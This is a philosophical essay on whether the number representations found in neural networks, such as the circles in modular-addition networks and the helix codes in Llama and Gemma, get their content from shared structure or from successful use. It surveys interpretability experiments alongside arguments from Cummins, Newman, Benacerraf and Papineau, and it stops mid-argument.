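Štefánik and colleagues then ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength. The same 63 frequencies ranked highest in all eight models. They chose the cut-off of 63 because it was the largest at which the models agreed perfectly, so it shows how far the agreement extends and was not a test fixed in advance. Random word pieces did not show the same agreement.

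To follow the code beyond the embeddings, Štefánik and colleagues built a probe that reads a number from a state by matching it to a set of waves. They trained the probe on numbers in recipes, medical codes, dates and mathematical problems, and tested it on numbers left out of the training data. In six models, the probe was correct more than 80% of the time at nearly every layer, and most of the exceptions were in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one layer also worked on most other layers of the same model.

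Štefánik and colleagues conclude that number representations are "broadly interchangeable". Their evidence is strongest within a single model, where they moved probes from layer to layer. Between models, they showed that the embeddings have the same pattern of similarities and the same leading frequencies, but they did not test whether one model's number state still works when put into another model. They found a structural correspondence between the vehicles of different models, which does not yet establish what those vehicles represent. The models could share a structure because they all learned arithmetic or because they all learned from similar text. In networks trained only on addition, Fu and colleagues found that the way the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether the waves appear.

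Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct the models' wrong answers. For each one, they constructed a state that their probe would decode as the correct result and blended it into the model's own state. At the best layer and strength, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The corrections show that the models respond to these constructed states, but they are weaker evidence that a cleaner wave pattern makes a model more accurate, because each state also supplied the right answer.

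### Causal tests in Llama and in newer models

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) filled part of the gap left by Kantamneni and Tegmark. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February, although it encodes the months on a circle of twelve and could instead move six places round that circle.

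They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions along which swapping a state's coordinates between two runs changes the answer in a predicted way. When they took the part of the state that carries the result in the August question and copied it into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14. Across the month questions, this worked more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Llama never answered with a month. Copying from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February.

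The sum appears at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Accuracy on addition falls from 95% to 24% without these neurons, but only to 86% when they are the only ones left in the layer. They fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the sum at its group's period, and its output pushes the state in some direction on the circle of that period. Within a group, the pushes add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on the circle. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two period-2 neurons, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as one would expect if the smallest circle helps to separate neighbours.

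Llama's neurons also have a way to multiply that GPT-J's lack. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one addend through the first weighted sum and the other addend through the second. This could supply the products in the angle-sum formulas. In plain addition, however, both weighted sums respond to both addends in all 28 neurons, so the mechanism is less clear.

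These findings matter for the debate about structure in two ways. First, Llama has a circle that matches the cycle of months exactly, but it does not appear to use that circle when it adds six to August. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the month circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The circle may play a part in converting 14 to February, which they did not study. Second, the same 28 neurons handle both "August" and "8", which makes it harder to maintain that their activity represents only written digits. Still, people often write August as 08, so a model could learn to pair the two from text alone.

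The helix explains a newer model less well. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B in *Beyond the Readout*. The model accepts images as well as text and writes numbers one digit at a time. Using distributed alignment search, they found 22 directions in layer 43 of 48 that control its answers to addition and subtraction problems with results from 0 to 99. Replacing one problem's coordinates along all 22 directions with another's made the model give the other problem's complete answer 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the task. Gemma's states also show a clear circle of period 10, but the 11 directions closest to the waves recovered only 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% for the corresponding 11 in Llama. Setting the waves directly to the values for a chosen number made that number the model's first choice about 5% of the time in Gemma, which is close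 to chance, and 52% of the time in Llama.

The 23% and 84% figures are not quite comparable, because the 11 directions were half of the 22 in Gemma but more than two thirds of the 16 that Juan and colleagues used for Llama. Gemma's other 11 directions recovered only about 7% on their own, and the full effect appeared only when both halves were present. So a model can have number states with visible circles and still depend heavily on something else to produce its answers.

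Juan and colleagues found a different kind of shared structure in Gemma. When they applied the directions that control answers to written problems to the same operation shown in an image, they recovered 53% of the effect. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit the image problems raised recovery to 91%. The model therefore preserves the relations among numbers across text and images but uses partly different directions for each.

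They also separated the 22 directions into nine that affect which digit the model writes next and 13 that have no direct effect on that choice. In one test, the state carried 52 along the nine directions and 57 along the 13. The model wrote 5 and then usually 7. Across such cases, when the experimenters supplied the shared first digit, the second digit matched the number along the 13 directions 77.6% of the time. The 13 directions therefore hold more than the digit the model is about to write. Juan and colleagues say they hold an abstract number, but the same geometry appears when the model only has to repeat a number from its prompt. A stored two-digit numeral that the model has yet to write out would also explain that result.

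Juan and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main experiments on Ministral 3 14B. This extends causal work on addition beyond the models of 6 to 8 billion parameters in which causal tests supported the helix, but it supports a shared geometry of numbers rather than the helix itself. Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters. The closest result from a commercial model concerns counting. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text along curved surfaces in its activation space and uses them to place line breaks.

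## The view that shared structure fixes content

A navigator can learn how far apart two harbours are by measuring the distance on a chart, without sailing between them. This works because distances on the chart stand in the same relations as distances at sea. Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, gives a general account of such cases. A structural representation depends on a structure it shares with the thing it represents, so we can draw conclusions about the thing by reasoning about the representation, which Swoyer calls surrogative reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* holds that every acceptable theory of scientific representation must explain such reasoning, and gives the example of a doctor learning about a patient's bones from an X-ray.

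Swoyer also counts the reduction of the natural numbers to sets as a structural representation. In a common version of that reduction, 0 is the empty set and each later number is the set of all the numbers before it. The number 3 is the set containing 0, 1 and 2, and "smaller than" becomes "is a member of". A mathematician can prove something about these sets and carry the result back to the numbers. In the networks that add with circles, the later layers operate on the stand-ins without anyone needing to reason about them.

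### The strong and the moderate claim

On the strong version of the structural view, a structural correspondence is enough to fix what a state represents. On the moderate version, content depends partly on the correspondence and partly on something else, such as how the system uses the state. Swoyer's account, which requires common structure, is compatible with either version.

The philosopher Robert Cummins comes closest to the strong claim. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, sums up his position as "A representation, on Cummins' view, is an isomorph. Full stop." On this view, a representation represents everything it is isomorphic to, and each equally.

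In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, Cummins (1996) does not let a representation's use determine its content, because he wants to allow for error. He imagines a chess program that looks ahead to the position after a certain series of moves. It needs a table describing that position, but it builds one describing a slightly different position, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects a move it should have considered. Cummins calls the position the program needed to represent the *target*, and the position the table describes its *content*. The error is the mismatch between them. If the table's purpose also determined its content, the table would describe the target whatever was in it, and there could be no mismatch.

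The distinction between content and target applies to the damaged adding network that answers 100 + 50 with 38. The output state has the content 38 because of its place on the circle, but its target is 37, and the circle's structure does not supply that target. Cummins derives targets from the functions of mechanisms. Millikan reports that he would explain those functions by something like her own theory, in which a mechanism's function depends on what it was selected for doing. On her reading of him, an isomorph by itself is neither correct nor mistaken, and is not about anything until the system applies it to a target. So if content has to determine when a state is accurate, even Cummins does not think that structure alone fixes content.

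O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, base content on second-order resemblance. A wax figure resembles its sitter directly, by having a nose of the same shape. Second-order resemblance is a structural correspondence, so representations need not share any property with what they represent. This suits number states, since an activation pattern for 9 is not itself ninefold. Cummins mostly writes about structure within one representation, such as the squares in a chess table. Millikan objects that the important structure often lies between representations. When a bee dances to show the direction of nectar, rotating the dance by 20 degrees changes the direction it indicates by 20 degrees. The important structure for number states likewise lies between the states.

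Philosophers also appeal to structure to explain what makes a state a representation at all, which is a different question from what it represents. Artiga (2026) lists about a dozen philosophers who think that exploiting a structural correspondence helps to make a mechanism a clear case of representation, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's remark that a consensus is emerging around structural views. Artiga sets aside the use of structure as a theory of content, so this consensus is not evidence for the strong claim. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that even plants have structural representations. If Morgan is right, an adding network could have them without having anything like a mind.

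### Why the view suits numbers

The structural view does not require causal contact between numbers and a network, because the network's states can mirror the relations among numbers without it. Cummins says he finds numbers and sets unavoidable, though he has no idea how to give a physical account of them.

The view also explains why operations on the states give correct sums. If the network's way of combining states is isomorphic to addition modulo 113, combining the states for two numbers always produces the state for their sum. This single isomorphism explains all 12,769 correct answers. A lookup table could also be right every time, but each answer would need its own explanation.

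Another attraction of the view is that it can give content to states that no checker has tested. Training gave the main network of Nanda and colleagues no answer for about 8,900 of the possible pairs. Suppose 100 + 50 is among them. On the structural view, the state that the network produces for this pair has content if it has a place in the structure. This advantage is limited, because 100 and 50 both occurred in other pairs that did have labels. Critics also object that the view gives content to correspondences that play no part in the processing.

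### Resemblance runs both ways

An old objection to resemblance theories is that resemblance is symmetric but representation is not. If the positions on a circle are isomorphic to the remainders modulo 113, then the remainders are isomorphic to the positions, because the one-to-one map between them can be reversed. But nobody thinks that the number 37 represents a pattern of activation. A further problem is that everything is isomorphic to itself, though few things represent themselves.

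Using homomorphisms does not avoid the problem. A homomorphism can run in one direction only, as the map from whole numbers to remainders does, but that direction need not match the direction of representation. The many-to-one map runs from vehicles to numbers when a network has many slightly different activation patterns for one number, and from numbers to vehicles when whole numbers share a position on a circle. In both cases, if there is any representation at all, the vehicles represent the numbers.

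O'Brien replies that the objection treats representation as a relation between a vehicle and an object, when it also has a third term, interpretation. A vehicle is interpreted when it triggers thoughts in a subject or changes what the subject is disposed to do. Later layers respond to the network's circle, but nothing responds to the number 37 in order to deal with the circle, so the relation runs only from the circle to the number. The philosopher of science Mauricio Suárez treats direction as one condition on scientific representation and the capacity to support surrogate reasoning as another. In *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, Contessa argues that direction depends on a user who interprets the vehicle in terms of the target.

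O'Brien's reply is adequate, and it weakens the structural view only slightly. O'Brien concedes that resemblance alone does not make something a representation, but resemblance may still determine what a vehicle represents once some process interprets it.

### Newman's objection and a case with five states

The more serious difficulty goes back to a criticism of Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell held that we know only the structure of the unperceived world, not the qualities of the things in it. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this amounts to almost no knowledge. For any collection of things, and any structure possible for that number of things, some system of relations among them has that structure. So if we know that the world has a certain structure, but not which relations produce it, we know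 only how many things there are.

The same argument works for network states. We can label any five states, *p*, *q*, *r*, *s* and *t*, from 0 to 4 in any order, just as we could label five pebbles. We can then define a relation by saying that two states combine to give a third whenever their labels add up to its label modulo 5. The table shows three of the possible labellings.

| Labelling | *p* | *q* | *r* | *s* | *t* | *q* combined with *r* |
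|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | *s* |
| B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | *s* |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | *t* |

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 labellings, but some of them define the same relation. Labelling B comes from A by doubling every label modulo 5. Doubling preserves sums, so A and B agree on every pair of states. Multiplying the labels by 3 or 4 has the same effect. The labellings therefore fall into groups of four, which gives 120 / 4 = 30 different relations on the five states, each isomorphic to addition modulo 5. For 113 states, the same reasoning gives 113!/112 relations, or about 2 × 10¹⁸².

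If the existence of a correspondence were enough for content, any five pebbles would represent addition modulo 5. An untrained network would also represent addition modulo 113 as well as a trained one does, because its 113 embeddings, though arbitrary vectors, already stand in relations isomorphic to addition modulo 113 simply because there are 113 of them. The strong claim would then leave out everything researchers discovered when they found the circles.

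Cummins saw that a theory like his might make content indiscriminate, and he accepted the mathematicians' use of "representation" only on the condition that this did not happen. Millikan thinks he has not met that condition. She argues that before anyone can say a map is isomorphic to Chicago, someone or something must settle which objects and relations count in the map and in the city, and which correspond to which. Without a rule that settles this, the table in the chess program could represent any position.

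### Restricting the relations

Most replies accept Newman's reasoning but deny that all relations are equal. Isaac (2019) describes several of these replies in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*. David Lewis, answering a related argument by Hilary Putnam, held that some relations are more natural than others and that only the more natural ones are eligible to give our words their meaning. Russell acknowledged the force of the criticism in a letter to Newman and proposed a relation that holds among experiences and that we can also perceive.

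Newman had considered a restriction of this kind. A relation is fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things on a list. Suppose there are four events named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation holds between *a* and each of the others but between no other pairs. This relation is not fictitious, because "denoted by letters of different alphabets" picks out the same pairs. Similarly, if we painted numbers on the pebbles, we could define each of the 30 relations by the painted numbers. The defender then has to separate important relations from trivial ones, and Newman saw no way to do this for events when we know only their structure. Researchers know much more about a network because they can inspect its weights and activations, so his pessimism does not fully apply.

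They could, for instance, admit only physical relations, such as distances and angles between activation patterns. Suppose training has spaced the five states evenly around a circle in the order *p*, *q*, *r*, *s*, *t*, and the relation must be addition of angles. Only five of the 30 relations then remain, one for each state that could serve as zero, and the shape of the circle doesn't determine which one is zero. For example, *q* and *r* combine to give *s* if we measure from *p*, but *r* if we measure from *q*. The geometry also doesn't distinguish the network's states from five pebbles evenly spaced in a ring.

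Putnam argued in 1988 that physical facts are also too easy to match, since one can divide the behaviour of any physical system into states that match any finite program. Isaac answers that Putnam invents the structure after the fact. There are as many fractions as whole numbers, so one could invent an ordering of the fractions that matches the usual ordering of the whole numbers. The usual orderings would still differ, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. A claim of isomorphism makes sense only for structures picked out beforehand, and Isaac adds that we need some reason to expect the isomorphism, such as a mechanism that produces it. In vision, the wiring from the eye to the brain provides one.

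This is a good answer to Putnam, but it is hard to apply to numbers, because they aren't wired to a network. The nearest equivalent is training, which adjusts the states until the outputs match the labels. Isaac also lets the choice of relations depend on the methods of whoever is studying the system. *The structural view of representation* (Ghins, 2025) likewise describes how scientists select properties of a gas, such as pressure, volume and temperature, and organise them into a structure. Both are plausible accounts of scientific practice, but for a network, both would make content depend on the researchers again.

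The remaining restriction is to count only relations that the system's own processing responds to. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* argues that isomorphism is too liberal a condition if the structure of the vehicles is unconstrained, and that an isomorphism must be used to be an ingredient of content. Suppose a device with five states is given all 25 ordered pairs of them, and we record which state it produces for each. If it adds modulo 5, the record matches exactly one of the 30 relations. The restriction excludes the pebbles because they produce nothing.

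Even this relation leaves four possible labellings, because addition alone determines which state stands for 0 but not which stands for 1. With modulus 113 there are 112 labellings, and they correspond to the frequencies of the circles. For example, 37 lies at the same angle on the circle of frequency 2 as 74 does on the circle of frequency 1.

Cummins cannot adopt this restriction without changing his theory, since he holds that a representation keeps its content even when the system cannot use it. Another defender of the strong claim might say that the processing only selects the relevant relation and the correspondence then fixes the content, but this works only for a device that never goes wrong. Suppose that wear makes the device produce *t* from *q* and *r*, while the other 24 results stay the same. Its operation is no longer isomorphic to addition modulo 5 under any of the 120 labellings.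 If its actual processing selects the structure, its states have stopped representing remainders, and *t* is not a wrong answer. To call *t* a mistake, we have to say what the device is supposed to do, which requires facts about its function, its history or its success. Restricting the relations to those the processing responds to therefore saves the moderate claim but gives up the strong one.

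## Support from mathematical structuralism

A defender of the strong claim can still appeal to the view, held by many philosophers of mathematics, that there is nothing more to a number than its relations to other numbers. On this view, numbers differ from coasts, which have other features besides distances, so a chart can show the right distances and still be a chart of the wrong coast. If this view is right, a network state that stands in matching relations to other states might already have everything it needs to represent a number.

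### Why numbers are not sets

In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) imagines two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their fathers then tell them which sets the numbers are. Ernie learns John von Neumann's construction, in which each number is the set of all smaller numbers. Johnny learns Ernst Zermelo's, in which each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it.

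| | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty set | the empty set |
| 1 | {0} | {0} |
| 2 | {0, 1} | {1} |
| 3 | {0, 1, 2} | {2} |
| Does 3 belong to 17? | yes | no |
| How many members has 17? | 17 | 1 |

Both children can prove the ordinary laws of arithmetic and count marbles. They disagree only about questions such as whether 3 belongs to 17, and the other people they ask find these questions baffling.

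Benacerraf argues that if the number 3 is a set, it must be one particular set, and there must be some reason to prefer that set to its rivals. But the two constructions differ only in ways unconnected to how anyone uses number words. Gottlob Frege's older proposal, that 3 is the class of all three-membered classes, is no better supported, and consistent set theories with the usual apparatus contain no such class. Benacerraf concludes that numbers are not sets. He then extends the argument to objects of every kind, since any sequence with the right order would serve equally well. He writes that "the whole system performs the job or nothing does," meaning that what matters is the structure the members of the sequence form together.

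### Positions, patterns and possible systems

Structuralists agree that arithmetic describes a structure but disagree about what structures are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes several versions. For Michael Resnik, numbers are positions in patterns, and numerals refer to those positions. He deliberately gives no rule for when two patterns are the same. Stewart Shapiro treats structures as objects that exist whether or not anything has them. We can think of a position in such a structure as an office that different things can hold, or as an object in its own right.

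Geoffrey Hellman reads "2 + 3 = 5" as a claim about every possible system that satisfies the standard axioms for whole numbers. In any such system, the things that play the roles of 2 and 3 must add up to the thing that plays the role of 5. He also assumes that such a system is possible, since otherwise "2 + 3 = 6" would be true as well. Philosophers call his view eliminative because it avoids positing structures as separate objects, and they call Shapiro's view non-eliminative.

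Hellman argues that Shapiro's view runs into Benacerraf's problem again, as Horsten (2018) explains in *Generic structures*. If we rearrange the positions in Shapiro's number structure, for example by exchanging 3 and 5, we get another system with the same structure. Shapiro would need to explain why arithmetic is about the original system and not the rearranged one.

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, uses some of these terms to classify research on neural networks. Culcu chose five papers from an initial 27 and judged what each assumes about the structures that networks learn. Three treated these structures as products of design and training, which Culcu calls structural idealism. One was eliminative, one was non-eliminative, and none treated the structures as features of the world that networks discover. Culcu concludes that machine learning has "overwhelmingly"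 adopted a pragmatic view. This conclusion is far too strong, since it rests on five papers chosen partly because they were easy to follow, and one person did all the selecting and classifying. Culcu also defines eliminative structuralism as the view that only structures exist, which is almost the reverse of Hellman's position.

A survey of what researchers assume about representations cannot show what those representations are about. But Culcu does suggest one relevant test. If networks discover real patterns, networks with different designs should converge. Several families of language models have similar number codes, but they may have acquired them from similar text.

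### Having a structure and being about it

Structuralism would support the strong claim through an argument like this:

1. A number is only a position in a structure, so nothing about it matters to arithmetic except its relations to other positions.
2. A state therefore represents a number if it represents the corresponding position.
3. A state represents a position if it has the matching place in a system of states with the same structure.
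4. The states on a network's embedding circle have the same structure as the remainders modulo 113.
5. Therefore, those states represent the remainders modulo 113.

The argument depends on structuralism about remainders as well as whole numbers, but this is a small extension. Any two systems with the structure of addition modulo 113 are isomorphic, and mathematicians talk about that structure as one thing, whatever the systems consist of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Structuralism* says that things of any kind can have a mathematical structure, so activation patterns can have one too.

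Premise 3 is the weak step. The set {0, 1, 2} has the same place in Ernie's sequence (von Neumann's) as {2} has in Johnny's (Zermelo's). If having a matching place were enough, each set would represent the other, and both would represent the number 3. But Ernie's sets are not about Johnny's. A mathematician can use one sequence to stand for the other, but then the mathematician's use makes it a representation. Similarly, the even numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on have the structure of the whole numbers, and 6 has the place among them that 3 has among the whole numbers, yet 6 does not represent 3.

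Shapiro compares positions in a structure to offices. The treasurer of a club holds a position that consists of relations to the chair, the members and the bank, but the treasurer is not a statement about that position. In the same way, a state might occupy position 37 without representing it. On Hellman's version of structuralism, the difference between occupying a position and representing it is even greater. If we analyse addition modulo 113 as he analyses ordinary arithmetic, its theorems are general claims about every system of the right kind, including the network's states. Arithmetic would then be true of the network, as geometry is true of a round table, but this would not make the network's states about arithmetic.

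A structuralist can give up premise 3 and defend the weaker claim that, once something else makes a state a representation, its place in a structure can determine which number it represents. Newman objected to Russell that knowing only the structure of the physical world leaves out what has that structure. The structuralist replies that nothing is left out in the case of numbers. A map of Chicago must represent that city rather than another with the same layout, but a representation of 37 does not have to single out one set or other object from rivals with the same structure.

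I think this reply is right about what numbers require, and it removes much of the worry that a network has no causal contact with them.

It supports only the moderate claim, however, because something other than structure still has to make the state a representation.

Benacerraf himself holds that structure is not enough, because a number word gets its identity both from its place in a sequence and from the rules for using that sequence in counting. He disagrees with W. V. Quine, who thought any sequence of the right form would do. Benacerraf also distinguishes counting objects, such as marbles, from merely reciting the numbers. The small modular networks do neither, but Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to counting objects when it tracks the number of characters in a line.

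Benacerraf also sketches a view on which there are number words but no numbers. The words work like a yardstick for measuring sets, and asking what they refer to is as misguided as asking what the parts of a yardstick refer to. On this view, activation patterns could function as number words without referring to anything, if the network used them in the right way.

### Which state is 1

Even the weaker claim requires the structure to determine which number a state represents, but addition modulo 113 leaves 112 possible labellings. To see why, suppose we relabel the remainders so that every correct sum stays correct, and let *c* be the new label for 1. Since 2 is 1 + 1, its new label must be 2*c*. The new label for 3 must be 3*c*, and in general

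new label of *a* = *c* × *a* (modulo 113)

If *c* were 0, every remainder would get the same label. Each of the other 112 values of *c* gives every remainder its own label, because 113 is prime. Exactly 112 relabellings therefore preserve addition, including the one with *c* = 1, which changes nothing.

Multiplying by 14, for example, turns 100 + 50 = 37 into 44 + 22 = 66, and both sums are correct.

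The same relabelling turns the circle of frequency 14 into a circle of frequency 1, because the new labels go around it in numerical order. The ambiguity remains when a network has several circles. The main network of Nanda and colleagues has frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Under the new labels, its frequencies are 1, 3, 11, 36 and 54, and the account of how it adds is just as good.

The ambiguity does not affect which sums are correct. If the network is supposed to add modulo 113 but damage makes it answer 38 to 100 + 50, that answer is wrong under all 112 labellings. A structuralist could therefore say that the states together represent addition modulo 113, although no fact determines which of them represents 1. This would fit Benacerraf's remark about the whole system, but it gives up the claim that structure fixes what each state represents.

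Multiplication would remove the ambiguity. Since 1 × 1 = 1, a relabelling that sends 1 to *c* can preserve multiplication only if *c* × *c* = *c*, and the only nonzero solution modulo 113 is *c* = 1. Doubling modulo 5, for example, preserves sums but turns the correct product 2 × 3 = 1 into the false equation 4 × 1 = 2. But a network that has learned only to add remainders has no operation for multiplying them. We can define multiplication on its states, but that relation would play no part in its processing.

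Ordinary addition of whole numbers avoids this problem. Doubling every whole number leaves the odd numbers unused, so it is not a relabelling of the whole system. In the helix code found in language models, multiplying the labels by 3, 7 or 9 preserves addition on the period-10 circle alone. But if the code has to preserve ordinary sums from 0 to 99, 1 must keep its label, because any larger label for 1 would give 99 a label above 99.

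### The dispute over indiscernible positions

Philosophers of mathematics have argued about similar symmetries for other reasons. *Structuralism and the Identity of Indiscernibles* (Ketland, 2006) calls two positions structurally indiscernible if some rearrangement that preserves the whole structure moves one to the other. The standard example is *i* and −*i*, the two square roots of −1. Swapping them throughout the complex numbers leaves every sum and product correct.

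John Burgess and Jukka Keränen used such cases against structuralism. They argued that if a position is nothing more than its relations to other positions, then structurally indiscernible positions should be identical, and *i* would equal −*i*, which is absurd. The same reasoning would reduce addition modulo 113 to just two positions, zero and one other, because all 112 nonzero remainders are structurally indiscernible.

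James Ladyman replied that two positions can differ by standing in a relation that neither has to itself. For example, *i* and −*i* add up to 0, but neither adds up to 0 with itself. Similarly, 2 is the double of 1 modulo 113, but 1 is not its own double. Ketland objected that the relation "adds up to 0" already uses identity, and that some structures have distinct positions with no such relation between them. He saw no reason why structuralists should have to define identity.

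Leitgeb and Ladyman (2007), in *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology*, reach a similar view. Mathematicians recognise a graph of two unconnected dots, although nothing distinguishes them. The number of dots is simply part of the graph's structure. Button (2006), in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, is suspicious of such indistinguishable objects and proposes treating statements about structures that contain them as statements about other systems.

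These replies may save structuralism from the objection, but they do not determine which state represents 1. Nobody doubts that the network has 113 different number states. The difficulty is closer to a puzzle Ketland mentions in a note, about how anyone can pick out one of two indiscernible positions. Button points out that *n* and −*n* are indiscernible among the integers under addition, so any system with that structure has it in two ways. By the same reasoning, the network's states have the structure of addition modulo 113 in 112 ways. Ladyman's relation shows that 1 and 2 are different, but it also holds between 2 and 4.

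Doherty and Dewhurst (2022) observe in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* that computing devices have a similar ambiguity. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, and OR if high voltage stands for 0.

Mathematicians usually deal with such symmetries by adding labels. Räz (2015), in *Say My Name*, argues that they tell positions apart by "coordinates", properties that do not belong to the structure itself. In a network, the input tokens could be the labels, and the state for 1 would be the one that the token for 1 produces. But this leaves open what makes that token stand for 1. In the modular networks, the input lists are interchangeable, and multiplying every label by 14 leaves the table of sums unchanged. Only the experimenters' names distinguish the token for 1 from the token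 for 14. Language models learn from text in which people use "1" to count, order and multiply things, so their tokens have connections that the modular networks' tokens lack. If those connections determine which state represents 1, that state's content depends partly on how people use the numeral.

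## The view that success fixes content

Structure alone gives no standard for calling a state wrong. Success-based accounts take that standard from the behaviour a state guides: the state's content is the condition under which the behaviour succeeds. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's contribution to *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. In his example, a chicken stops eating a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. Ramsey suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. He meant the proposal for simple cases and set aside beliefs that people put into words.

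J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990. As Nanay (2012) explains in *Success semantics*, Whyte held that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the actions it causes will fulfil the desires behind them. Someone who wants a cookie and believes the cookies are in the cupboard will open it, and she will get a cookie if they are there.

She will also need to be right about where the cupboard is, so the truth of one belief rarely guarantees success. *The Teleological Theory of Representation* (Papineau 1993) gives the usual reply, that each belief contributes to many actions, alongside different beliefs each time. We can treat these cases as simultaneous equations and solve for all the truth conditions together.

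A harder case is one where the cupboard is locked and she doesn't know it. She fails even though all her beliefs about the cookies may be true. Whyte answered that she must also have a false belief that nothing stands in her way. Nanay objects that people can act without such a belief, as long as they don't believe there is an obstacle. If we define the extra belief as whatever else must be true for her to succeed, the claim that true beliefs guarantee success becomes true by definition.

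Simon Blackburn agreed that "no fact guarantees success in action" but defended a weaker theory, on which a thought's content has to help explain the successes that do occur. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) argues that unforeseen obstacles undermine this version too. Such obstacles matter less for an adding network, because its output goes straight to the checker and little besides a faulty label could make a correct answer count as a failure.

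### Functions that come from training

Whyte's principle explains truth in terms of the fulfilment of desires, so it needs a separate account of what would fulfil a desire. Without one, David Papineau writes, we are trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns. He bases that account on biological function. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces this approach, called teleosemantics, to works that Ruth Millikan and Papineau published in the mid-1980s.

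The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories on which a representation's content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. A thing's function is usually what it was selected for doing. On these theories, a representation can therefore be wrong. A plastic ice cream can make you believe that there is an ice cream in front of you, but responding to plastic is not why the ability to form that belief survived.

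Besides genetic selection, Papineau counts individual learning, as when a pigeon learns to press a bar for food. Training a network is similar enough to qualify. Each step changes the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels, and the changes accumulate. Neither the pigeon's learning nor the network's training involves competition between individuals.

An adding network has no desires, so agreement with the checker takes their place. A number state then represents whatever condition makes that agreement more than an accident. Suppose damage causes the token for 100 to produce the state that the token for 101 used to produce. Given 100 + 50, the network now answers 38 instead of 37. Training shaped the later layers to use that state when the input was 101, because the answers then matched the labels. The state now occurs when the input is 100, so it misrepresents the input. The later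 layers are working as they should, so we can locate the mistake as well as detect it.

By the same reasoning, if the worn five-state device was selected for producing *s* from *q* and *r*, its new answer *t* is an error.

A history of success also gives us a reason to ignore structure that played no part in that success. Many relations on the 113 states are isomorphic to addition modulo 113, but nearly all of them made no difference to whether an answer matched its label. The wave components that Nanda and colleagues could delete without harming performance are also poor candidates for content, at least if they never helped the network answer correctly.

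Some structure may survive training for reasons other than helping the network match the labels. Nanda and colleagues also penalised large weights, so a feature of the states could persist because it keeps the weights small. Papineau discusses a similar complication in people. Evolution may have disposed them to believe they will come through a battle unhurt, because those who believe it don't flinch. The belief serves that purpose even when it is false. Papineau answers that content depends only on the normal purpose of beliefs, which is to guide action so that it satisfies desires. The corresponding answer for the network is that only a feature's contribution to matching the labels helps fix what the states represent.

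Despite these advantages, many people find one consequence of the view hard to accept. If someone generated random weights and they happened to equal those of a trained network, the two networks would give the same answers to every sum, but only the trained one would represent anything. Function theorists usually accept this, for the same reason they deny that a pattern worn into rock by rain is a map, however well it matches a coastline.

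Another worry is that the view is circular. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* discusses Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that theories of this kind tie content too closely to success for content to explain it. If "this state represents 37" meant only "this state leads to accepted answers", it could hardly explain why the answers are accepted. The paper replies that attributing content can still explain success well. The historical version can do this fairly simply, because successes in training fix the content and the content then helps to explain later answers, including answers to new pairs.

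### True sums hold in every situation

In another essay, *Teleosemantics*, Papineau describes a representation as dividing the possibilities into those that make it true and those that do not. "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" divides them, since he might never have gone. But 7 + 5 is 12 in every possible situation. If the content of a state is the condition under which actions based on it succeed, then "7 + 5 = 12" and "100 + 50 = 150" seem to have the same content, because both conditions always hold.

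In *Facts and Propositions*, Ramsey denies that there is anything to explain, because he treats the propositions of pure mathematics as tautologies, which exclude no possibility and so express no belief. Papineau asks how, if at all, the truth of a mathematical judgement could matter to the success of an action, and leaves the question open at that point.

Papineau does answer a milder form of the problem. Snow is white and grass is green, so the belief that snow is white will serve its purpose if and only if grass is green, even though the belief is not about grass. He starts with the parts of beliefs. The concept of snow also appears in beliefs about skiing and blocked roads, and grass has no bearing on whether those beliefs succeed.

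Number states have parts to play in many sums, too. Take two input states, *x* and *y*, and suppose we already know what the output states mean. When the network receives *x* twice, the checker accepts 14. When it receives *x* and *y*, the checker accepts 12. If success means getting the sum right modulo 113, then

2*x* = 14 and *x* + *y* = 12
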